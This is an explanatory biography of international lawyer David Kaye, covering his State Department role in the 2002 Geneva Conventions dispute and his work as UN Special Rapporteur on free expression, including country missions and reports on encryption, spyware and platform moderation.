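# David Kaye: from State Department lawyer to UN free-expression rapporteur

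## How did Kaye become an international lawyer, and what did he do before his UN appointment?

David Kaye is an American international lawyer who teaches at the University of California, Irvine. He is best known for serving from 2014 to 2020 as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to monitor and report on that subject. He had previously worked in a rather different field, first as a US State Department lawyer for ten years, where his work included the law of war, and then teaching and writing about the prosecution of war crimes.

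The dates of Kaye's career come mostly from his own curriculum vitae. Several institutions publish biographies that agree with it, but they probably got their facts from him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

- 1990: BA in rhetoric, University of California, Berkeley
- 1995: law degree (JD), Berkeley
- 1995–2002: attorney-adviser at the State Department in Washington
- 2002–2005: deputy legal counselor at the US embassy in The Hague
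- 2005–2007: visiting assistant professor, Whittier Law School
- 2007–2012: founding executive director of the human rights law program at UCLA School of Law
- 2012 to the present: UC Irvine School of Law
- August 2014 to July 2020: UN Special Rapporteur
- from 2020: independent board chair of the Global Network Initiative, which sets standards for how technology companies answer government demands; UC Irvine School of Law's *David Kaye*, his current faculty page, has this post in the past tense
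- from February 2024: US member of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law

### The law of war and the law of free expression

Kaye's career has involved two bodies of international law. One is international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, which applies in war. It does not ban soldiers from killing one another, but it regulates how they do it and how people who are not fighting or have stopped are treated. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which the United States ratified in 1955. They cover the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians.

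Common Articles 2 and 3 appear in all four Geneva Conventions. Article 2 applies the Conventions in full to armed conflicts between member states. Article 3 covers conflicts "not of an international character" on a member state's territory and sets a much shorter list of minimum protections. It requires humane treatment, prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and degrading treatment, and bars sentencing anyone without a proper trial.

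Human rights law applies in peacetime too, and limits what a government may do to the people under its authority, its own citizens included. The main UN treaty on civil liberties is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the United States joined in 1992. Its Article 19 treats opinion and expression differently. Everyone may hold opinions "without interference", and the article allows no exceptions to that. A government may not punish a belief, however dangerous it considers the belief to be. Expression, which includes seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it, can be limited, but only if the restriction passes a three-part test:

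1. The restriction must be set by law, in terms clear enough for people to know what they may not do.
2. It must serve one of the aims that the article lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so a government cannot use a harsh measure where a milder one would do.

Suppose a government jails a journalist for "false news" about an epidemic. The government has to show that the punishment passes all three parts of the test. It easily passes the second, because public health is on the list of permitted aims. It may well fail the first, because "false news" is so vague, and it will probably fail the third, because the government could have published a correction. Much of Kaye's later work as rapporteur consisted of applying this test, but for the first half of his career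 he worked mainly on the Geneva Conventions.

### Training and the State Department

Kaye was interested in foreign affairs before law school. According to a biography from his UCLA years, attached to the video *Guantanamo & the Law & Politics of U.S. Detention Policy* (2012), he worked at a Middle East think tank in Washington during the first Gulf War, then wrote as a freelancer from the former Soviet Union about minorities in the newly independent states. His CV includes a 1992 magazine article on Central Asian politics, which is consistent with that account. As a law student at Berkeley he wrote about UN military forces and the US Constitution, and about whether a president may place American troops under foreign command.

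In 1995 Kaye joined the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, which advises the Secretary of State on international law and represents the United States before international tribunals. In an oral-history interview for the Witness to Guantanamo project, *Taft, William Howard, IV*, William H. Taft IV, who headed the office from 2001 to 2005, described its ordinary business as cases at the International Court of Justice, diplomatic immunity, treaties under negotiation, and disputes with other countries over their legal obligations.

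Lawyers in the State Department's legal office move between subjects, as Kaye did. He handled legal issues arising from the Cuba Libertad Act of 1996 (Helms-Burton). Title III of the act lets Americans whose property the Cuban government confiscated sue companies that later profit from it, including foreign ones. Kaye published an article on Title III and international claims in 1997. He was also, by his own account, the office's principal lawyer on nuclear non-proliferation. In 2000–2001 he served as special assistant to the Legal Adviser. His UCLA-era biography lists him as principal staff attorney on humanitarian law from 1999 to 2002, so either he held both jobs at once or the dates are imprecise. The same biography lists four Superior Honor Awards, a State Department prize.

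### The dispute over the Geneva Conventions in early 2002

US forces went into Afghanistan in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, to fight al Qaeda and the Taliban, which then ruled most of the country. In January 2002 the first captives arrived at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war, and whether it covered these men mattered for two reasons. First, a state may not try a prisoner of war merely for having fought, and the Defense Department was planning to try some of them before military commissions. Second, the War Crimes Act, a federal statute of 1996, makes it a crime to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or to violate common Article 3, but those parts of the statute would not apply if the Conventions did not.

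On 9 January, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the White House and the rest of the executive branch, had a draft opinion ready. SourceWatch's *Legal Arguments for Avoiding the Jurisdiction of the Geneva Conventions* attributes the draft to John Yoo and Robert Delahunty. They argued that Afghanistan under the Taliban had been a "failed state" and was therefore no longer a party to the Geneva Conventions, and that even if it was, the President could suspend them. They also argued that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, did not constrain the United States.

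Taft's office had two days to reply. In his covering letter of 11 January, *Your Draft Memorandum of January 9* (2002), Taft told Yoo that the draft's main factual assumptions and its legal analysis were both "seriously flawed". The attached comments rely on the distinction between a state and its government. "Failed state" is a term from political analysis, and a country keeps its treaties even if its government has collapsed or nobody recognizes that government. France, Belgium and the Netherlands continued to exist as states when Germany overran them in the Second World War. The United States had never broken off diplomatic relations with Afghanistan, and an accredited Afghan consular officer had stayed on in New York. The factual premise was also doubtful, because the Taliban had controlled as much as 90% of the territory.

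The State Department lawyers then explained what would follow if Yoo and Delahunty were right. Afghanistan would have left the UN and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States could not complain under the Conventions if someone mistreated captured Americans. With no law of war in force, American soldiers would lose their immunity as combatants and could be charged with murder. The military commissions would also lose their legal basis. Other countries might prosecute American officials and "their advisers", a group that would include Yoo.

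Taft's request was modest. He argued that Article 5 of the Third Convention required a tribunal to decide individual cases where there was doubt, not that all the Taliban were prisoners of war. He even told Yoo that he also wanted to find legal authority for treating the Taliban as the government thought best, if such authority existed. His letter concentrated on the Taliban, where his case was strongest, rather than on al Qaeda.

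Taft later recalled that the Justice Department disagreed and sent forward something very close to its draft. The final opinion, *Application of Treaties and Laws to al Qaeda and Taliban Detainees* (22 January 2002), kept the central conclusions. It held that al Qaeda was not a state and so could not be a party to a treaty. Common Article 3 did not protect its members either, according to the opinion, because the drafters of 1949 had meant it to cover civil wars inside one country. The opinion also concluded that the President could suspend the Conventions as regards Afghanistan, and that the failed-state theory gave him sufficient grounds. If he chose not to, he could still find that the Taliban did not meet the treaty's definition of a prisoner of war.

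The two offices were partly answering different questions. The Justice Department lawyers asked what bound the President under American law, while Taft asked what the United States owed to other countries. They could both be right about custom, since a president's actions can put the country in breach of a customary rule even if no American court will enforce it against him. But this difference does not justify the failed-state argument. Whether a country has stopped being a party to a treaty is a question of international law, and Taft's office knew of no established state that had ever ceased to exist through internal conflict and the lack of an effective government. The Supreme Court later rejected the narrow reading of common Article 3 in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), holding that the article did protect detainees in the conflict with al Qaeda.

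Taft learned only afterwards that the President had adopted the Justice Department's approach. He went to Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who asked for the matter to be reopened. According to The New York Times's summary of his memo, Powell warned that rejecting the Conventions would weaken the protection of American troops and reduce support among the country's allies. Taft recalled that at the White House meeting that followed, the State Department no longer pressed the legal case, because there seemed no point in telling the Attorney General that he had the law wrong. Powell instead argued that the President should follow the Conventions as a matter of policy, whether or not the law required it.

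President Bush's order of 7 February, *Humane Treatment of al Qaeda and Taliban Detainees* (2002), partly satisfied both sides. He accepted that he had the power to suspend the Conventions but declined to use it, so they would apply to the conflict with the Taliban. They would not apply to al Qaeda, and common Article 3 would protect neither group. He declared all Taliban detainees to be unlawful combatants, without the individual hearings that Taft had wanted. He told the armed forces to be humane to all detainees, but to follow the principles of the Conventions only where that was appropriate and "consistent with military necessity". This instruction did not extend to the CIA. According to Slate's guide to the memos, CIA lawyers had asked for their operatives to be excluded from any pledge to follow the spirit of the Conventions.

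Taft thought at the time that his side had done "rather well". On paper it had stopped the failed-state theory from overriding the Conventions, but the detainees gained little. Taft said he was very unhappy to learn in 2004 of a 2002 Justice Department memo on torture that nobody had shown him.

### Kaye's part in it

In his CV, Kaye writes that he "led" the State Department's effort to apply the Geneva Conventions in the conflicts that followed 11 September. PEN America's short biography, *David Kaye*, describes him as the department's principal lawyer for humanitarian law and an advocate within government for applying the Conventions to the detainees. Neither source includes evidence for this, but e-mails that the State Department cleared for release in December 2004 provide some.

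On 11 October 2001, days after the bombing of Afghanistan began, Kaye sent colleagues a basic paper on the law of armed conflict, press guidance on the status of captured persons and a background note on the status of terrorists. The chain, *The Papers* (2002), shows that he forwarded all three to his colleague David Bowker on 9 January 2002. The Justice Department's draft has the same date, but Kaye added no explanation that would connect the two. In September 2002 Bowker passed the papers on again, commenting that they were good.

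On 18 January, between Taft's reply and the final Justice Department opinion, Kaye asked State Department and Pentagon officials in *URGENT CLEARANCE -Status of Detainees* (2002) to approve guidance for embassies facing questions about Guantanamo. A week later, in *Standards for Interrogation* (2002), he sent one of the office's senior lawyers a summary paper he had "put together" with help from two colleagues on how interrogators at Guantanamo should behave. American diplomats in Geneva marked their cable about the Red Cross's reaction to the President's decision, *ICRC Moderates Reaction to U.S. Statement on Geneva Conventions* (2002), for the attention of Taft, Edward Cummings and Kaye.

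Kaye was one of the office's main working lawyers on the subject, and he worked on it from the first week of the war. It is harder to say whether he led the effort. Taft signed the reply of 11 January, and said that no one person could have written it and that "a lot of people" had worked on it. These e-mails don't tie Kaye to particular passages or record what he argued in meetings. It may be fair to say that he led the staff work, but others ranked above him. The evidence for his advocacy is his own word and the general position of his office.

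After leaving government, he returned to the subject in "The Legal Bureaucracy and the Law of War," published in the *George Washington International Law Review* in 2006, and in a 2007 article on the *Hamdan* judgment, written with Steven Solomon.

### The Hague

Later in 2002 Kaye moved to the US embassy in The Hague, where most international courts sit. His CV gives his title there as deputy legal counselor, while a biography published by the International Criminal Court gives it as "Legal Adviser", which is easy to confuse with Taft's title. He was the embassy's liaison to three institutions. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a temporary court that the UN Security Council had created in 1993, was then trying Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president. The Iran–US Claims Tribunal has handled financial claims arising from the Iranian revolution since 1981.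 The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Kaye was also co-counsel for the United States in cases before courts and tribunals in The Hague, though neither his CV nor the biographies name the cases.

The International Criminal Court opened in The Hague in July 2002. It is a permanent court for individuals accused of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and it may act only where national courts are unwilling or unable to. Two months earlier, the Bush administration, for which Kaye was working, had renounced the US signature on the court's founding treaty, although it was helping another war crimes court in the city.

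### Teaching and writing, 2005–2013

After he resigned, Kaye became a visiting assistant professor at Whittier Law School in Costa Mesa, California, in 2005. He taught international law, trade law and property there and directed a center on international and comparative law. He also soon began to publish his views on the International Criminal Court. *Foreign Policy* published his essay "Don't Fear the International Criminal Court" in February 2006, and writing in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2009, he urged the new Obama administration to re-engage with the court. But when the court's member states met in 2010 to decide whether it should also try leaders for starting wars, he opposed the idea, calling it "a jurisdiction the International Criminal Court does not need".

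From 2007 to 2012, Kaye was founding executive director of UCLA's International Human Rights Law Program and taught a clinic, a course in which law students do real legal work under supervision. Berkman Klein Center's *David Kaye* credits him with founding the clinic and co-founding the program. The clinic dealt with accountability for international crimes, a subject close to his earlier work in The Hague.

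His main policy work of these years was *Justice Beyond The Hague*, a report published in June 2011 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. It starts from the premise that international courts can try only a handful of people, usually leaders, while a war or genocide leaves thousands of suspects. Most of them will be tried at home or not at all. Kaye therefore wanted the United States and other donors to put more money and expertise into national investigators, prosecutors and judges. The United States could support such trials without joining the International Criminal Court, which was an obvious political advantage. But the governments that most need help often have something to hide, and training does not make a prosecutor independent.

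In "Stealth Multilateralism", which *Foreign Affairs* published in 2013, after his move to UC Irvine, Kaye argued that US presidents had learned to work around the Senate on treaties. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which by then was refusing even uncontroversial ones. Presidents instead followed the rules of treaties that the country had never ratified, such as the law of the sea, and cooperated with institutions that it had not joined. Kaye thought this useful but second best, because a country outside a treaty has less say in how the rules develop. A later president can also drop such a practice more easily than a ratified treaty.

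Very little of this work concerns speech. A 2013 article deals with how American states can carry out the ICCPR, but most of Kaye's other writing from these years is about war, courts and crimes. In a 2023 interview with York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he said that before the UN appointed him he had "dabbled" in freedom of expression and had not written much about it.

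## How did Kaye carry out the UN mandate from a law school?

The UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, created the post of Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression in 1993. Kaye was the fourth person to hold it and the first American. Rapporteurs get travel expenses and some staff support from the UN human rights office in Geneva but no salary, so most keep another job. The Coordination Committee of Special Procedures, which represents the UN's independent human rights experts, has complained that states create these posts without properly funding them.

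A rapporteur may write to any government about an alleged violation or a problematic law, even if the country has not ratified the ICCPR and the victim has not gone to court. He may visit a country only if its government agrees. He also reports every year to the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly. He cannot compel anyone to act, so governments can ignore his letters and reports. His influence comes mostly from publicity, though judges do read UN experts' reports. In *The Financing of UN Experts in the Special Procedures*, Puppinck and Bonneau (2021) found 140 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that refer to such reports, and they meant this finding as a criticism.

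The Council named Kaye in June 2014, and he took office on 1 August. According to Freedex's *Former UN Special Rapporteur*, a page on his mandate's website, his three-year term was renewed in 2017 and he served until 31 July 2020.

Kaye told York that it was "a bit weird" for an American to get this job. Many people abroad think that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech is fundamentally different from that in Article 19 of the ICCPR. He considers this overstated, but American courts do protect a good deal of racist speech that other democracies ban, and the United States joined the ICCPR with a reservation on that point.

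Kaye was fairly new to the subject, so he spent part of his first six months asking campaigners what worried them. At a meeting in London in December 2014, about a year and a half after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, people repeatedly raised the connection between privacy and free expression. Kaye also recalls that representatives of groups at risk of abuse often opposed state censorship on their behalf and asked for the means to respond themselves.

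### The International Justice Clinic

At UC Irvine, Kaye directed the International Justice Clinic, a law school clinic like the one he had taught at UCLA. According to Freedex, its earlier projects mostly concerned former political prisoners in Burma, US border policy, support for the International Criminal Court, and human rights in Los Angeles County. After his UN appointment, the clinic's students also worked for the mandate.

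The students contributed to all three parts of the job. They researched surveillance, access to government information, hate speech and other subjects for the thematic reports. For the communications, the UN's term for a rapporteur's letters, they looked into individual cases, including threats against journalists and activists. Some also went on the country missions. UCI Law (2020) quotes Kaye as saying that the missions were in some respects the most meaningful part of the work, because he and his students learned things from officials and activists that they could not have learned at a desk. A former student, Zoë McKinney, said that he had taught her to look at human rights "through a lens other than the American judicial system". This account comes from a university press release, which presents the clinic favorably without specifying who drafted what.

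Students leave after a semester or two, so Kaye also needed permanent lawyers. He had two legal advisers over the period. Amos Toh, who trained in Singapore and New York, had worked on government surveillance at the Brennan Center for Justice. Sofia Jaramillo, who trained in Colombia and New York, had worked with two holders of the equivalent post for the Americas.

According to UCI Law, Kaye sent nearly 1,500 communications to governments over the six years, or about 250 a year. Puppinck and Bonneau count roughly 600 a year from all the UN's experts, so Kaye's name may have been on two in every five. However, rapporteurs often sign letters jointly, and he cannot have been the main author of them all. The UCI Law figure also does not measure how many governments replied or changed course.

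### Who paid for the work

Kaye's CV lists these grants from the period, without amounts:

- Ford Foundation, from 2015: UC Irvine's work on freedom of expression
- Norwegian foreign ministry, 2015–2020: work at the UN human rights office
- European Union, 2016–2019: work on freedom of expression, human rights defenders, and peaceful assembly and association
- MacArthur Foundation, 2017: a conference on disinformation
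- Open Society Foundations, 2019–2020: digital rights
- Knight Foundation, 2019–2021: a project on social media and the oversight of content moderation

The UN's code of conduct forbids a rapporteur to accept any "gift or remuneration" for work under the mandate. But in 2011 the Human Rights Council welcomed extra contributions from states, preferably for the experts in general rather than for a chosen few. It did not mention private foundations. Many experts have concluded that they may accept a grant to their university, because the money pays for assistants and research and does not go to them personally.

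Puppinck and Bonneau, of the European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian legal group in Strasbourg, disagree and argue that a few Western foundations have "captured" the system. They name Kaye mainly in footnotes and annexes. According to their figures, the Ford Foundation recorded three grants to UC Irvine to assist his mandate: $100,000 in 2015, $100,000 in 2017 and $150,000 in 2019. Kaye's declarations to the UN for 2015–2019 add up to only $150,000 from Ford, plus $62,500 from Open Society.

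Puppinck and Bonneau single out the discrepancy for 2019, when Ford recorded $150,000 and the UN declaration showed $50,000. This may just be a matter of timing, since a foundation can record a grant in full when it awards it, while the university spends it over several years. Dainius Pūras, then the rapporteur on health, gave a similar explanation for a gap in his own figures, but it did not satisfy Puppinck and Bonneau.

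The EU money is also hard to trace. It went to a joint project of three mandates, including Kaye's, and he declared it in 2018 and 2019 without giving an amount. A member of the European Parliament put the whole project at $1.75 million in a 2021 parliamentary question.

Incomplete declarations are a fair criticism, but they do not show that donors influenced what Kaye wrote. Puppinck and Bonneau's best evidence of influence is that Open Society described one of its grants as partly for "influencing" the rapporteur on slavery. They have nothing similar on Kaye. Two of the Ford grants did specify a focus on online communications, which became his main subject, but by his own account he had found that subject at the consultations of 2014, before the first Ford grant. Ford probably paid for something he already wanted to do. That still gives foundations some power over the UN's agenda, because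 experts who share their interests can do more than others.

Martin Scheinin, a former rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, replied to the critics in EJIL: Talk!'s *A dishonest attack on UN human rights mechanisms*. They had interviewed him for an hour and used none of it. He explained that his university applied for the grants, kept them in its general bank account, spent them under its ordinary rules and accounted for all of the money. Scheinin does not discuss Kaye, but Kaye's declaration for 2019 also describes the Ford money as passing through his "home institution". This is a good answer to the suggestion that rapporteurs pocket cash, but a weaker one to the question of agendas, and Scheinin's own grants came from governments, not private foundations. Puppinck and Bonneau also recommended that experts publish their funding agreements, which seems sensible whatever one thinks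 of the rest of their report.

### Japan, April 2016

Kaye made seven official missions, to Japan, Turkey, Tajikistan, Mexico, Liberia, Ecuador and Ethiopia. Puppinck and Bonneau say the norm is two a year, which would have meant twelve over his term. But a rapporteur depends on invitations, and the pandemic ruled out travel in his last months.

The Japanese government invited Kaye to visit in December 2015, cancelled, citing scheduling difficulties, and then invited him again. He visited from 12 to 19 April 2016. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2017) on the mission to Japan, he praised the country's freedom online but was mainly concerned about television.

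Article 4 of Japan's Broadcast Act tells broadcasters to be "politically fair" and not to distort the facts. Kaye objected to a government ministry enforcing these rules, though not to the rules themselves as professional standards. He also objected to the minister's power to order a broadcaster to suspend operations. Two months before his visit, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, had confirmed in parliament that this power covered breaches of Article 4. No government had ever used it for that purpose, but Kaye argued that its existence made ordinary political complaints more intimidating. In November 2014, for example, the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wrote to the networks asking for neutral election coverage, including in the choice of guests. Within a week it complained to TV Asahi about a report on the economy, citing Article 4. In April 2015 an LDP panel summoned officials from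 TV Asahi and the public broadcaster, NHK, to discuss particular programs. Kaye wanted an independent regulator to replace the ministry.

Kaye thought the Japanese press was partly to blame for its own weakness. Journalists in Japan tend to stay with one company for decades and belong to company unions, so they have little solidarity with journalists at other companies. Much official news goes through *kisha* clubs, associations of mainstream media reporters that generally exclude freelancers and foreigners, and a reporter who asks awkward questions risks losing access.

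Kaye also examined how Japan teaches the history of the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into brothels during the Second World War. In 1997 all seven approved history textbooks for junior high schools covered the subject. From 2012 to 2015 none did, and from 2016 one did. He objected to government influence over how textbooks treat the subject.

The government answered at length. In its written comments, Government of Japan's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2017), it dismissed most of his facts as "hearsay information or assumptions". It made several specific points:

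- The ministry would suspend a broadcaster only for repeated and harmful violations, and only if self-regulation had failed.
- Ministers from the previous governing party had interpreted the law in the same way.
- No global standard requires an independent regulator, and some countries that have one also fine broadcasters, which Japan does not.
- Japan's commercial broadcasters had themselves opposed an independent regulator, because they feared that it would lead to more regulation.

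The last point is the most awkward for Kaye, because representatives of media associations had also told him that they felt no pressure. Most of the journalists who told him the opposite would speak only in confidence, so outsiders cannot check what they said. But the government did not really answer his structural argument. A fine from an independent body differs from a suspension by a politician whom the broadcaster may have just criticized, and the power to suspend can deter people even if no one uses it.

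The government complained that Kaye had ignored its earlier comments. He did make some changes after this round, though his main conclusions stayed the same. In the draft, he described possible government interference as a "threat" looming over the media, and in the final version he called it a "potential risk". He corrected his account of how NHK's governors get their posts. He kept an allegation that NHK had held an unpublished internal inquiry into delayed or cancelled programs, but added the government's denial.

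Soon after the visit, Kaye heard allegations that officials had ordered intelligence staff to monitor at least one person who had helped to arrange his meetings with civil society. In a communication to the government, he warned that such monitoring, if confirmed, would be "an act of intimidation and reprisal". The government repeatedly denied the allegations. Kaye had no power to demand documents or question witnesses, and could do little more than record both versions.

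Three years later he drafted a follow-up report on his country visits. The Japanese government responded with another set of comments (Government of Japan, 2019), continuing the dispute a year before he left office.

### Turkey, November 2016

The problem in Turkey was imprisonment. Kaye began a five-day visit on 14 November 2016, four months after a failed coup in which more than 200 people died. The government had declared a state of emergency and announced that it was suspending some of its obligations under the ICCPR and the European Convention on Human Rights. International law allows such a suspension, called a derogation, in a serious emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

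The Turkish government had invited Kaye. Freedex's *UN expert urges Turkey to release detainees amid grave concern* (2016) lists officials, journalists, artists, lawyers and detainees among the people he met. He saw five detained staff members of the opposition newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, but the justice ministry did not let him see eight other writers and journalists. A government's invitation evidently does not guarantee the rapporteur access to everyone he wants to meet.

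Kaye publicly criticized Turkey's government months before his formal report came out. On the last day of his mission there, he accused it of "draconian measures" against the press, artists, opposition voices and people online, as Freedex (2016) reported. On 30 November, Reuters published his article about the crackdown, which the headline described as "witch-burning". The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2017) on the mission followed in June.

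In that report Kaye acknowledged the coup attempt and the government's argument that its emergency decrees responded to the threat. But Turkey already had a severe anti-terrorism law and punished criticism of the president. According to the UN Human Rights Council's summary, the old laws and the new decrees together gave the authorities wide discretion, with less and less outside review, to act against journalists, academics, judges, civil servants and human rights defenders. Kaye judged that conditions for free expression were the worst in decades, and perhaps in the country's modern history. He asked Turkey to release everyone detained in recent years for exercising their right to free expression.

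Turkey submitted written comments, which the UN attached to the report, but did not do what Kaye asked. In April 2018 a court in Istanbul convicted more than a dozen *Cumhuriyet* staff on terrorism charges. The state of emergency ended that July, but parliament put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The report may have helped the prisoners' lawyers and supporters by giving them a UN finding to cite, but any effect on the government is hard to find.

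### Ethiopia, December 2019

Ethiopia looked more promising. Earlier governments had refused to admit UN rapporteurs, and none had visited since 2006, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Abiy Ahmed, who became prime minister in 2018, had eased restrictions on speech and the media, though the reforms had slowed by late 2019. Kaye visited at the government's invitation from 2 to 9 December 2019 (UN Human Rights Council, 2020). Abiy received the Nobel Peace Prize the day after the visit ended.

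Kaye gave the government credit for its reforms. Freedex (2019) quotes him as calling the country's human rights record less than two years earlier "atrocious", and he described the reforms since then as encouraging but fragile. He wanted other countries to support them, but he also had two main criticisms.

The first was about internet shutdowns. Ethiopia's only internet provider was state-owned, so the government could disconnect the whole country. It had done so nine times in 2019, mostly during national exams and public protests, according to VOA News' *Ethiopia* (2019). One brief shutdown came on 5 December, while Kaye was there. Officials told him they were stopping a cyber-attack on financial institutions. That is a legitimate aim, but a shutdown is hardly proportionate to it, since it also cuts off hospitals, businesses and reporters. Kaye urged the government to promise not to use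 shutdowns again.

He also criticised a bill against hate speech. At the press conference covered in Al Arabiya's *UN expert urges Ethiopia to stop internet shutdowns revise hate speech law* (2019), he called for changes to protect free expression. The government faced a real problem, since ethnic violence was spreading and people were inciting it online. But Ethiopia had only recently stopped jailing journalists and activists in large numbers, and a broadly worded speech offence would make it easy for this government or a later one to start again.

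Ethiopia filed written comments on Kaye's report, as Japan and Turkey had. Its parliament passed the hate speech law in February 2020, two months after the visit. At the end of June, a month before Kaye's term expired, the killing of the singer Hachalu Hundessa set off deadly unrest, and the government shut down the internet nationwide for about three weeks.

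## What did Kaye argue about encryption, platforms and artificial intelligence?

A rapporteur chooses the subjects of his thematic reports, and Kaye wrote seven of his about digital technology. Two of these, on the technology industry as a whole (2016) and on internet access providers (2017), were mostly preparation for the later ones. He also reported on whistleblowers and journalists' sources, access to information held by international organizations, general trends in censorship, the pandemic, and academic freedom.

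Kaye based his arguments throughout on Article 19 of the ICCPR, which protects opinion absolutely and sets a three-part test for limits on expression. In 2015 he followed convention by applying it to governments, but by 2018 he was asking private companies to apply it to themselves.

### Encryption and spyware

In his first report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015), Kaye asked whether human rights law protects people who encrypt their messages or hide their identity online, and how far a government may stop them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. The sender usually locks it with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key will open it. This hides the contents but not who is talking to whom. To hide that too, people need an anonymity tool such as Tor, which relays traffic through several of its thousands of servers.

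Part of Kaye's argument is that where a government censors the internet or punishes critics, these tools may be the only safe way to read and speak, so a restriction on them also restricts expression and must pass the three-part test.

Kaye's point about opinion was more original. He argued that people now keep their opinions on devices, in drafts, search histories and e-mail archives, and that someone who fears government surveillance may never look a subject up and so never form a view on it. The right to hold opinions is absolute, so a limit on encryption that interferes with it cannot be justified. But Kaye did not apply this argument fully. If everything on a laptop counted as opinion, even a police search with a warrant would breach that right, yet he accepted that courts may order the decryption of a particular suspect's messages. On nearly every practical question he returned to the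 three-part test.

The main dispute at the time was about backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that would let the authorities read encrypted messages. The British prime minister, David Cameron, and the director of the FBI, James Comey, had recently appeared to call for them. Kaye replied that governments had not shown that encryption defeated their investigations, since they still had wiretaps, location tracking and ordinary surveillance. Criminals and foreign spies can also find a weakness made for the police, so a measure aimed at a few suspects makes everyone less secure. For similar reasons he opposed key escrow, in which users must deposit copies of their keys with the government or a third party. He also opposed making people register SIM cards in their own names, which nearly 50 African countries required or were about to require.

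Kaye's claim about other methods is the weaker half of his argument. When only the users hold the keys, a warrant served on the company produces nothing readable, and a suspect may refuse to cooperate. Kaye admitted that governments also have a duty to protect life and face a real dilemma. A government could in principle produce the evidence he asked for, but that would not solve the security problem. He also noted that the UN's own human rights staff in Geneva had no end-to-end encrypted e-mail.

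Spyware gets around encryption by taking over the phone, where the messages are readable. In a report published by the United Nations (2019), Kaye called for an immediate moratorium on the global sale and transfer of private surveillance tools until rigorous human rights safeguards were in place. In his press release, *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019), he extended the call to the use of the tools, which he said were "not subject to any effective global or national control".

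This proposal was blunter than anything he had suggested on encryption, and it depended on governments that were often the industry's customers. When the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on new digital technologies a few weeks later, it cited several earlier reports and resolutions but not his report, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur's call for halt to spyware sales* (2019).

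### Human rights law as a rulebook for platforms

The ICCPR binds states, not companies such as Facebook. For his content moderation report, also titled *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), Kaye visited the headquarters of Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and GitHub, though only one company answered his call for written comments. He used the term "platform law" for the companies' rules, which governed the speech of billions of people with little explanation and hardly any appeal. Twitter's terms let it close an account "for any or no reason". Companies had removed evidence of war crimes and posts by minorities reclaiming insults, while women and minorities complained that threats against them stayed up.

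Governments often made this worse. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 threatened companies with large fines if they did not quickly remove unlawful posts, which gave them a reason to delete anything doubtful. Officials elsewhere bypassed the law by reporting posts as breaches of the platform's own rules. Such removals generally apply worldwide, and no judge reviews them.

Kaye proposed that companies base their speech rules on human rights law. A company with users all over the world cannot sensibly adopt one country's law, and "community standards" can mean whatever the company wants. He also thought that following human rights law would put a company in a better position to refuse a government's demand for censorship. He relied on the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid harming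 people's rights, check whether they are doing so, and remedy any harm. He conceded that the principles are not binding.

His report on online hate speech, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019), contains a useful example. Suppose a platform wants to ban a derogatory word for an ethnic group. A government could not ban the word as such, because using a slur is not necessarily incitement. The company would have to take its rule through the same three parts:

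1. **Legality.** "No hateful content" is too vague. The company must say which groups it protects and what counts as a violation. It should make clear that journalists may quote the word when reporting on abuse. Kaye also wanted companies to publish decisions in real cases, as a kind of case law.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The company can point to the rights of others, for instance if abuse drives members of the group off the platform and so costs them their own freedom of speech. It should not make its own judgments about national security or public order, but wait for a lawful order from a state.
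3. **Necessity and proportionality.** Deletion is only one of the options. The company could attach a warning, limit how far the post spreads, stop its author from earning money, or make it easier to block him. Following the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad, Kaye suggested looking first for a tool that leaves the speech alone, then choosing the least intrusive one, then checking that it works.

Kaye recommended judging individual posts by the six factors in the Rabat Plan of Action, guidance on criminal incitement from UN-convened experts: the political context, the speaker's status, intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. Under these factors, there is a strong case for removing a post in which a politician uses a slur before a large audience during ethnic riots, but not one in which a teenager quotes it from a song. A filter that deletes every post containing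 the slur would therefore probably fail the test, even if the rule behind it was acceptable.

Kaye did not hold companies to the same limits as states. A platform could still ban the slur outright if it explained in advance, in human rights terms, why its rule was stricter than international law. This is a realistic position, since few people want every website to carry everything a government must tolerate, but it is also a large exception.

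Users would need somewhere to complain, so in the 2018 report Kaye took up a proposal by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, for an industry-wide "social media council". It would resemble the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers. He also argued that states should leave decisions about illegal speech to courts and should not require companies to filter posts before publication.

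Kaye's short book *Speech Police* (2019) makes this case for general readers. It adds scenes from inside the companies and the story of Syrian activists whose videos of the war, posted as evidence of atrocities, disappeared from YouTube. Kaye is uneasy about both the companies and the governments that press them to remove more, since either is likely to end up ruling online speech. The UN reports contain the detailed legal argument.

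### Is the law definite enough?

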